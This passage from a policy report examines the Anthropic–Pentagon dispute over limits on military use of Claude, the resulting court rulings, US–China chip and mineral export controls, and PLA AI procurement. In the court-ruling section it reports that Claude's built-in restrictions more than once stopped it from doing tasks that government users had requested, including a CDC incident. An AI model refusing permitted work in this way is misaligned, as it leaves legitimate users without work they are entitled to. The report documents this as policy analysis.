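Hegseth also gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. (Officials and journalists often say "all lawful purposes" or "all lawful uses", which mean the same thing.) Defense One (2026) took the wording to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard for force in general. The wording also leaves the supplier no say over the Pentagon's internal policies. A drone that attacks vehicles without an operator's approval might comply with the laws of war but still need senior review under Directive 3000.09. If the Pentagon waived the review, a supplier that had agreed to "any lawful use" would have no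 grounds to object.

Hegseth also told programme managers to buy AI systems in replaceable parts, with interfaces that another company can use without the original contractor's help. This limits suppliers' leverage. If the army can swap one model for another in weeks, its loss from going without an input (*L*) is small for any single model on the market.

### Two limits that Anthropic would not drop

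Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the closest test so far of a supplier's condition on how a military uses a frontier model. Most of the facts below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, versions built for national-security work, since March 2025. By January 2026 the usage policy for Claude Gov was looser than the public one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both bans were in force when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and when it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth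 up to $200 million in July 2025. *Pentagon AI Integration and Anthropic* (Fattahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements of the same size.

The bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's general-purpose AI portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief.

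Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to make it supply Claude without limits. Lin thought the two threats were inconsistent, because one treats the company as a danger and the other as essential.

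Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defence. The formal letter reached the company on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract wording, commenting, "I think we are very close here".

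### Wartime use and the replacements

The US military was using Claude in operations throughout the argument. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude, through Palantir's software, in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Fattahi notes that the extent of Claude's role is disputed. Michael complained to the court that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation he did not name. He did not describe any attempt to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to it.

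Claude's part in the war with Iran is harder to establish. It was Maven's language model when the war began in February, and the phase-out allowed the Pentagon to keep using it. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the military said humans made the final decisions. That statement does not show which targets, if any, Claude helped find. If it is accurate, strikes that used Claude would not have broken Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare.

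The Pentagon replaced Claude fairly quickly. On 5 March it gave its staff 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Vincent reported that on 10 September Michael told reporters about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude, and that the Maven work had moved "months ago". Fattahi had expected that certifying and integrating a competing model would take at least 6 to 18 months. Michael also said Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both, but he was defending his own decision.

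Anthropic's competitors had already been moving towards the Pentagon's position. OpenAI dropped its explicit ban on military use in January 2024, and Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance work in February 2025. By February 2026, Fattahi writes, xAI had reportedly accepted all lawful uses at any level of classification, while OpenAI and Google were still negotiating over classified work. Pentagon officials acknowledged that the fight with Anthropic helped set the tone for those talks. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Amodei, in an internal memo that later leaked, dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater".

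The Pentagon therefore lost little by refusing Anthropic's condition, beyond the trouble of switching. It also kept Claude during the switch, because Trump had threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not cooperate. When *L* is that small, a recipient can refuse even a condition that would be easy to meet. The public quarrel had also made this condition harder to accept.

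### Undivided command or a supplier's limits

The Pentagon denied wanting to do what Anthropic had banned. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, an American radio station. The Pentagon mainly objected to letting a company interpret the bans.

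Fried makes the best case for that objection in *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. The key terms are vague. Some warships, for example, carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and people could reasonably disagree about whether software that helps to aim such a gun counts as lethal autonomous warfare. Fried argues that in a democracy such judgements belong to legislatures, courts and military authorities. Commanders who relied on several suppliers would also face differing policies, so an operation could satisfy one company's terms and break another's, and they might discover this in a crisis.

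Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. But a commander under attack would not want to make even that call, and voters cannot remove the executive who answers it. Thayer, who also filed a brief for the government, similarly stresses in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

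Anthropic based its argument on its knowledge of its own models. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the proposed limits came from how the models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. For instance, agencies can lawfully buy many kinds of personal data, and a model could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. Under "any lawful use", the company would have to help with uses that lawmakers had failed to foresee. Fried sums up Anthropic's position as saying that developers cannot disclaim responsibility for how customers use their systems.

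Amodei also accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. At the appeal hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said that a government dissatisfied with the model could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Each side's case has a gap. Anthropic based its limits partly on the model's reliability, which the Pentagon can test for itself. Such limits should end when the model improves, yet Anthropic also said that removing them would contradict its "deeply held values". The Pentagon described a veto that Anthropic had no technical means to exercise, because the company could not watch, alter or switch off a model already installed on military systems. Anthropic could decline to supply the next model, which matters more because the department wants every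 new model within 30 days.

Congress could settle much of the argument by banning the two uses in law. Elected officials would then set the limits and courts would interpret them, as the Pentagon's supporters want. The bans would also apply to every supplier, including those that have agreed to "any lawful use".

### Two laws and two rulings

The lawsuits concerned the designation and the wider bans; nobody disputed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. Hegseth had used two laws: section 3252 of the defence code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged his use of the first in California and of the second in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

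On 26 March, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government actions that Anthropic had challenged in California. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to grant a similar block. It weighed financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict" (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In June, the Pentagon reviewed the designation and kept it (Miller 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

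The final rulings in the two cases came a month apart. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the second ruling.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Law used by the Pentagon | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Was Claude a supply chain risk? | No | The Pentagon had "ample support" for saying so |
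| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The Pentagon's evidence under that law was a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. In court, the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody fully understands, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that this distrust came mainly from the company's criticism of the government, which the First Amendment protects. She also pointed out that officials had been discussing joint work on Anthropic's Mythos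 model since April, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit's majority gave more weight to Claude's behaviour. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users had requested. Lin had considered one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version instead of Claude Gov. She found no malice and noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The incident supports a modest version of the Pentagon's worry, because restrictions designed for the public can obstruct an official's legitimate work, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a war.

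Both results can stand because they concern separate decisions under separate laws, as the government argued, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). In practice, the Washington ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling lets the Pentagon exclude a contractor "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress had explained which threats it meant. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case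 Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

As long as the ruling stands, an American company that insists on a limit on military use of its AI risks losing more than the contract. Other suppliers can see that risk even if the Pentagon makes no new threats.

### What carries over to a foreign government

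Anthropic is a company under American law, so the dispute is only a partial guide to what would happen if a foreign government asked for the same limits.

A state's leverage, like a company's, depends on whether buyers have substitutes. Anthropic supplied all of Maven's language capability, but its position was weaker than it looked because several competitors could do similar work and wanted the contract. A government whose firms supply something with no substitute, such as EUV machines, would be much harder to bypass, though those machines are further removed from use on the battlefield.

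American officials would probably object more strongly to a veto held by a foreign government. If they would not let an American company decide what counts as autonomous warfare, they are unlikely to let a foreign ministry do so. A foreign government might meet less resistance if it privately asked the Pentagon to keep an existing rule, such as the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09.

A chip exporter would also find it hard to check whether a military kept to its limits. Anthropic had written its limits into a contract and still could not see whether the Pentagon kept to them, and a chip exporter would see even less.

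The Pentagon could not use the Defense Production Act against a foreign government or threaten its ministers with prosecution, but it could blacklist that country's companies. The president could raise tariffs or question a security guarantee, which might frighten a small ally more than a lawsuit frightens a company. Anthropic could sue, but Gupta points out that a foreign army that relies on an American supplier has no comparable legal recourse. A foreign government whose conditions Washington ignored would have to rely on diplomacy too.

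### What states have agreed among themselves

States can also set limits together. If the United States joined a binding treaty requiring human approval of each strike, a strike without approval would no longer be a "lawful use". A political declaration would not have that effect.

The main declarations on military AI come from the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits, held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Gupta reports that roughly 60 countries endorsed each of the first two texts but only 35 endorsed the third. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the third. Endorsements fell by about two-fifths over 17 months. That is less than Gupta's claim that the process lost half its participants in a year, but it is still a serious loss for a non-binding text.

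Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. More than 120 states support a legal instrument, according to Fattahi. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and that governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Even if the experts finish on time, the text will not be ready until late 2028, and it may not cover software that only suggests targets to an officer.

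Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while in the Chinese account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

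A rule requiring human control or human involvement could permit conduct that a rule requiring an officer to approve each strike would forbid. Suppose a commander launches armed drones in the morning and lets them choose their own targets until evening. The commander could claim that the drones were under human control because someone could recall them at any time, and that a human was involved because a person decided to launch them.

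The two countries were more precise in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. That agreement covers one very rare decision, while Bessent's version of the Shenzhen talks would cover thousands of decisions a day in a war like the one with Iran.

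## Whether bans on military use hold between rivals

Neither the United States nor China has made human control of military AI a condition of trade, whatever Presidents Trump and Xi agreed about it in Shenzhen. Instead, each tries to stop the other's armed forces from buying at all. The United States bans sales of advanced chips to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and China bans sales of dual-use goods to the American military. A ban on military users is the strictest end-user condition, and it is easy to write because nobody has to define acceptable conduct.

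There is good evidence that the American controls reduce China's total computing power, poor evidence that they keep chips from the PLA, and almost no evidence that they change how the PLA uses AI. Supporters of the controls often fail to separate these three claims.

### China's total computing power

Researchers compare stocks of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, so a chip that calculates twice as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as two. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, or about an eighth of the world's total. This includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

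China has few alternatives to American AI chips. Chips from American companies made up 96% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that its chips will stay three to four years behind until 2030. The immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Huawei has been using stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and with Chinese memory alone its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

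Factory capacity seems to be less of a problem. In an older forecast, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected SMIC to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and thought 20,000 would be enough to make millions of Huawei processors.

*U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) gives an even lower figure for Huawei. Bresnick cites reports that the company will make 750,000 of its newest chips this year, which would provide less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. Bresnick's comparison includes more companies than Epoch AI's, but that explains only part of the difference. On either figure, Huawei cannot replace Nvidia soon.

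The effect of the controls is best judged by comparing China's computing power with what it would have if American companies could sell freely, since a shortage could have other causes. The Washington think tank IFP projected that with no exports and no smuggling in 2026, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China. If Washington let Nvidia sell the B30A, a reduced version of its Blackwell chip, the ratio would fall below four. The figure of 31 depends on perfect enforcement, which the United States has never come close to achieving.

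### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the computing power in the country. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The researchers made two estimates, one from each end of the trade. At the export end, they started with indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. They discounted these for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled the result up to allow for undetected smuggling. The total depends heavily on how much smuggling investigators are assumed to notice. For example, if half the alleged chips arrived and investigators notice a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 600,000 (150,000 ÷ 0.25). It falls to under 190,000 if they notice 80% and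 rises to 1.5 million if they notice 10%.

At the Chinese end, the researchers multiplied the number of black-market dealers by each dealer's likely sales and got about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the export end. The rough agreement is reassuring, although both estimates rely partly on the same journalism.

Individual smuggling cases can be hard to settle. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and in late 2025 Nvidia's auditors could not find about 50,000 of them. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and that Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI lists the missing chips among its allegations, but its model includes the possibility that none went to China.

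The highest recent figure is in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which SemiAnalysis published on 4 December. According to its data, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other equipment, that is enough power for roughly 1.1 million H100s. The number of H100-equivalents would be higher, because newer chips do more work per watt.

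SemiAnalysis keeps many of its sources private, but part of its case uses public trade statistics. China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. China classifies imports by where they were made, while Taiwan classifies exports by where it shipped them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. The trade category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which SemiAnalysis considers possible only if many of the servers contained AI chips.

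SemiAnalysis values the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers. If each held eight B200s, that would be 220,000 chips, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 for earlier years gives about 1.2 million, which is close enough to make the 1.5-gigawatt figure plausible. However, this calculation assumes that every suspicious server was full of B200s, and SemiAnalysis's total depends partly on private data.

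Smugglers also obtain recent chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that equipment installed at a Chinese data centre included a GB300 rack, one of Nvidia's most powerful products.

Rented computing is even harder to estimate. The May 2026 post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The November rule on remote access might reduce the rented part.

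China's government now causes some of the shortage. American officials had approved sales of about 879,000 chips by May 2026, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China. If most of the approved chips were H200s, Beijing has kept out more computing power than Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. Some of those chips are waiting in Hong Kong, and companies may never have ordered others. Still, measuring the effect of American controls in 2026 requires separating it from the effect of Chinese controls.

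### What the PLA tries to buy

An army needs only a tiny share of these chips to run trained models. One per cent of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is 6,600 H100s, enough for 825 eight-chip servers, and one or two such servers can hold a copy of a large model. The United States could therefore halve China's computing power and the PLA would still have enough chips to run a targeting assistant.

The PLA publishes many of its purchase requests online to attract companies that have not worked with it before. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) examines more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 name specific chip models. Nvidia's A100, which the United States barred from China in October 2022, appears in 177 records, some of which may predate the ban. The 58 records that name the H100 are stronger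 evidence that buyers sought restricted chips, because Washington restricted the H100 before Nvidia began shipping it in quantity.

The buyers include the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles, and the Cyberspace Force. In January 2024 a Cyberspace Force unit asked for servers with A100-class chips that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. The largest contract in the study, worth about $55 million, was for a 474-node computing cluster for the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the US Entity List since 2015. That is about $116,000 a node, probably too little for eight H100s, so many of the nodes may have had older accelerators or none.

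WireScreen describes the PLA as "acquiring" chips, but many of the records are requests, which do not show that anyone delivered the chips. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* says more cautiously that military units and academies "sought out" specific models 540 times. WireScreen also found failed tenders and supplier shortages. John Costello, who wrote the study, concluded that the controls "raised the cost of acquisition at every stage" without cutting off access.

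Some of the suppliers were shell companies, including former food traders that became chip distributors on the day they changed their names. Others put Nvidia chips inside servers with approved Chinese brands. The PLA's logistics force instead signed a contract worth about $2.8 million with Paratera, a Chinese company, for computing time. The chips stay in Paratera's data centre and the force sends its work there, so customs officers have no shipment to stop. The American rule on remote access would not cover this, because it was written for data centres outside China.

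*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from CSET, draws on a larger collection of more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, though only some of them concern chips. The researchers used keywords and a language model to find and translate the documents, then read a large subset themselves. The PLA asked for systems to detect ships and submarines, choose targets, make deepfakes and control more than 80 aircraft at once. Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines were often three to six months, which suggests that the projects were experiments. The sample contains no classified documents, and the researchers could not tell which projects produced working systems.

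McFaul and Bresnick's later article, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, reported hundreds of PLA requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a military laboratory requested 16 H100s to research how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, using models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. In many other requests, the PLA required Chinese technology, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess how extensively it uses American chips.

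Universities are another possible route. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for about $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry, but this does not show that the chips went into military projects.

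Nvidia disputes the importance of such numbers. Its co-founder, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA would not trust American chips. A spokesman, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*, said that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, far more than the procurement documents mention. This is a fair point about training a frontier model, but it applies poorly to a cyber unit that wants to crack passwords or to the laboratory that needed only 16 chips.

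### Models that the PLA can download

The PLA does not have to train its own model, because Chinese companies publish theirs. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800 chips and released the weights publicly, so an army can copy them without permission from DeepSeek or the United States. The H200 rule is meant to restrict models trained on newly licensed chips, but it cannot recall weights already downloaded.

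Jamestown's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (October 2025) reports dozens of procurement documents over six months in which the PLA sought tools based on DeepSeek, a small number on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters saw a dozen such tenders from 2025 for its article *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs*, but could not verify all the ones Jamestown had found.

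The requests cover office work and combat. McFaul and Bresnick describe one for translation, document writing and flight-path analysis, another for controlling a group of uncrewed vehicles, and a third for a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions. 100 Trust, a private company and one of the larger contractors, builds its systems mainly on Huawei processors. Such a system may contain no American chips, even though its model was trained on them.

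Export controls can still affect the PLA by slowing the companies whose models it uses. McFaul and Bresnick argue that China's best models come from commercial laboratories, so restricting those laboratories will eventually hold back the armed forces too. This is the best argument that the controls have military value. It also means the ban on military buyers does much less than the limits on other buyers. Even those limits will not affect every system because, as Bresnick accepts, many computer-vision programs do not need advanced chips. He treats export controls as a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon time.

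### Whether the controls change the PLA's conduct

None of these procurement studies found a PLA unit that adopted a rule on human approval, testing or targeting because of American controls. Units did change how they obtained computing power, turning to intermediaries, rented chips and Chinese hardware.

The PLA has its own debate about safeguards. Jamestown quotes military researchers who worry about "black-box" decisions and want to preserve human authority. Researchers at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy noted that R1 is too large for small autonomous vehicles and that V3 sometimes gives unstable tactical advice, including over-aggressive target assignments. These researchers want oversight because the models make mistakes, and they would presumably want it regardless of what Washington allowed Nvidia to sell.

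A chip shortage could also make the PLA less careful, for example by leading units to run fewer tests, but nobody has shown that this has happened. The PLA's distrust of its own officers may be a stronger influence. Probasco and colleagues say the PLA wants decision-support systems partly to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. An army that trusts software more than its officers has less reason to require an officer to check the software.

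### China's ban on supplying the American military

On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States announced tighter controls on chipmaking, China's commerce ministry issued its own restrictions in *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024). The first clause is a ban on American military users and uses. The ban remains in force, and Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade measures, lists no end date for it.

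In November 2025, China suspended the second clause, which restricts exports of certain materials to every American buyer, and it recently extended the suspension (Wang, 2026, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*). An American maker of phone chips can therefore currently buy Chinese gallium, but a Chinese exporter cannot lawfully sell it to an American radar manufacturer for a military contract.

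China went further in October 2025 with a notice on rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets. The notice applied to military users in every foreign country, and to certain foreign-made goods if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. China has suspended these rules until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

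| Chinese rule | What it covers | How officials treat applications | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 notice, clause 1 | Dual-use items for US military users or uses | Prohibited | In force |
| 2024 notice, clause 2 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for any US buyer | Refused in principle | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| 2024 notice, clause 2 | Graphite for any US buyer | Stricter checks on users and uses | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
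| 2025 rare-earth notice, clauses 2 and 3 | Listed items for foreign military users, or for uses that could improve military capability | Refused in principle | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| 2025 rare-earth notice, clause 4 | Listed items for advanced chips, or for research on AI with potential military uses | Case by case | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

China's mineral rules come closest to addressing military AI in a clause that covers both research on AI with military potential and the making of advanced chips (MOFCOM 2025). Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, notes that the wording is almost identical to that of American rules on chips and AI for China.

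Case-by-case review would let Chinese officials ask an American laboratory what it planned to build. They could in theory approve rare earths for a medical model and refuse them for a targeting model. But the clause on case-by-case review does not distinguish a targeting model that requires an officer's approval from one that does not. If the Pentagon applied, the clause on military users would lead to a refusal for both kinds of targeting model.

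### What happened to American arms makers

Effects on weapons production are harder to measure than effects on prices. Reuters' *China Adds Controls on Rare Earths, Magnet Technology* (2025) reports that the broader rare-earth controls China introduced in April 2025 "caused massive shortages around the world" before agreements with Europe and the United States restored supplies. Those controls affected carmakers as well as arms makers.

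Public evidence about arms makers comes mostly from individual companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that a supplier of drone parts to the American military had delayed orders by up to two months while it looked for magnets from outside China. A trader had offered samarium, used in heat-resistant magnets for missiles and jets, at 60 times its usual price. Leonardo DRS, which makes infrared sensors, told investors that summer that it was using its safety stock of germanium.

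These accounts show delays and higher costs, but not how many weapons the United States failed to build. They are also not enough to separate the effects of the military ban from those of the general shortage. A Chinese seller who refuses to sell directly to an arms maker may still supply a trader in another country, and American gallium imports rose in 2025 despite the wider ban.

The Pentagon responded by paying for other sources. In July 2025 it agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs a rare-earth mine in California, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for its main product for ten years. Even before the 2024 notice, the United States had planned to stop relying on China for these parts. From January 2027, American law will generally bar the Pentagon from buying weapons with certain magnets made from Chinese rare earths. Both governments will then forbid much of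 the same trade, so China will have less to withhold.

### China's draft controls on AI

China may also restrict exports of AI itself. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers installing a restricted model overseas, but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for companies that publish open models.

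China's commerce ministry said that one aim of its new rules is to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. For now, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026).

A foreign army that wants a Chinese model could still download one that is already published. The draft could matter more for future models if Chinese laboratories stop releasing their best weights, because an army would then need a licensed copy for its isolated network, and China could attach conditions to the licence. Nothing in these accounts of the draft suggests that China plans to ask how a foreign army would select targets or supervise weapons.

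### Denial for the army, bargaining over everyone else

China and the United States have both bargained with their controls, but mainly over civilian trade. Bresnick argues that China's rare-earth controls frightened the Trump administration into a less aggressive technology policy. If so, they were effective leverage because China could cause widespread harm and credibly offer to stop. China later suspended the restrictions that hurt the most companies, and the United States likewise opened H200 sales to approved civilian buyers. Neither side has offered to lift its ban on the other's armed forces in return for better conduct.

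A rival has an obvious reason not to offer supplies in exchange for limits on their military use. Suppose China agreed to sell magnets for American drones on condition that an officer approved every strike. China would be helping to arm the force it most fears, in return for a promise it could not check in combat. The United States would face the same problem if it sold H200 chips to the PLA. But a permanent ban, like any unconditional denial, gives the supplier no leverage over how the rival's army behaves.

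The published rules of both countries are therefore meant to limit military capability rather than conduct. The two governments have discussed conduct separately from trade. Less than three weeks after Presidents Biden and Xi reached their agreement on nuclear weapons in November 2024, both countries tightened their export controls.

Probasco and colleagues still recommend talks with China about the responsible use of decision-support systems. They doubt the two countries will make binding commitments, but think the talks could help establish minimum technical standards. Neither country has offered chips or minerals in exchange for such standards, so each would have to want them for its own safety, for instance to keep a faulty model from starting a war.

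## Whether allied suppliers can shape how the United States uses military AI

If a state can use its control of inputs to change how a major power fights, this should be easiest when the two are allies. A rival that sold chips in return for restraint would be arming its enemy, but South Korean memory chips strengthen an army that protects South Korea, so a South Korean minister could ask for something in return. Allied officers also work beside American ones and have some chance of seeing how they use AI.

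In a March 2026 article, Ariga makes the fullest argument that allied suppliers can shape how the United States uses military AI. The article begins with a split between governments that want to field military AI within weeks and governments that first want legal reviews, testing and human oversight. The two groups measure success differently and mostly meet in different places, so they seldom argue with each other. The United States is in the first group and several of its closest allies are in the second.

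Ariga would therefore rely less on declarations and more on the supply chain. Diplomats usually object to a system after an army has designed, bought and deployed it, while suppliers are involved earlier. South Korea and the Netherlands have led the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, and both supply things that American AI companies cannot do without.

The strongest form of the argument hardly depends on threats. Allied forces have to agree on how to test and connect their AI systems anyway. If the countries that care most about testing write the requirements, American developers who want allied customers will build to them, much as manufacturers do with NATO message formats.

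Ariga makes four proposals:

1. Members of Pax Silica would agree on assurance requirements: systems that auditors can inspect, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), documentation and incident reports. Access to shared computing, supply chains or joint projects would depend on meeting them.
2. Members would adopt common rules for tracing, securing and updating data, because one partner's corrupted data could spoil a model that all of them use.
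3. Their forces would train together, test each other's systems and share lessons from accidents.
4. Governments would bring AI companies together to agree on terms, categories of risk and safeguards.

Only the assurance requirements involve withholding anything. The rest is persuasion and shared work, which could succeed without leverage. Ariga also cites the Pentagon's use of Claude after banning Anthropic as a sign of how much the Pentagon depends on private suppliers. That example is weaker now because the Pentagon has moved most of that work to competitors.

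Allied suppliers can change how American forces use AI only if four things are true. The United States must need what the allies supply. The allies must be able to act together and bear any resulting losses. The conditions they place on what they supply must be able to affect military operations. And the US government must prefer accepting those conditions to retaliating or finding another supplier.

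### What the American military needs

American AI companies need inputs from allied countries, especially Dutch lithography machines and South Korean high-bandwidth memory. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also lists optics, measuring equipment, wafers and chipmaking materials from Europe, Japan and South Korea.

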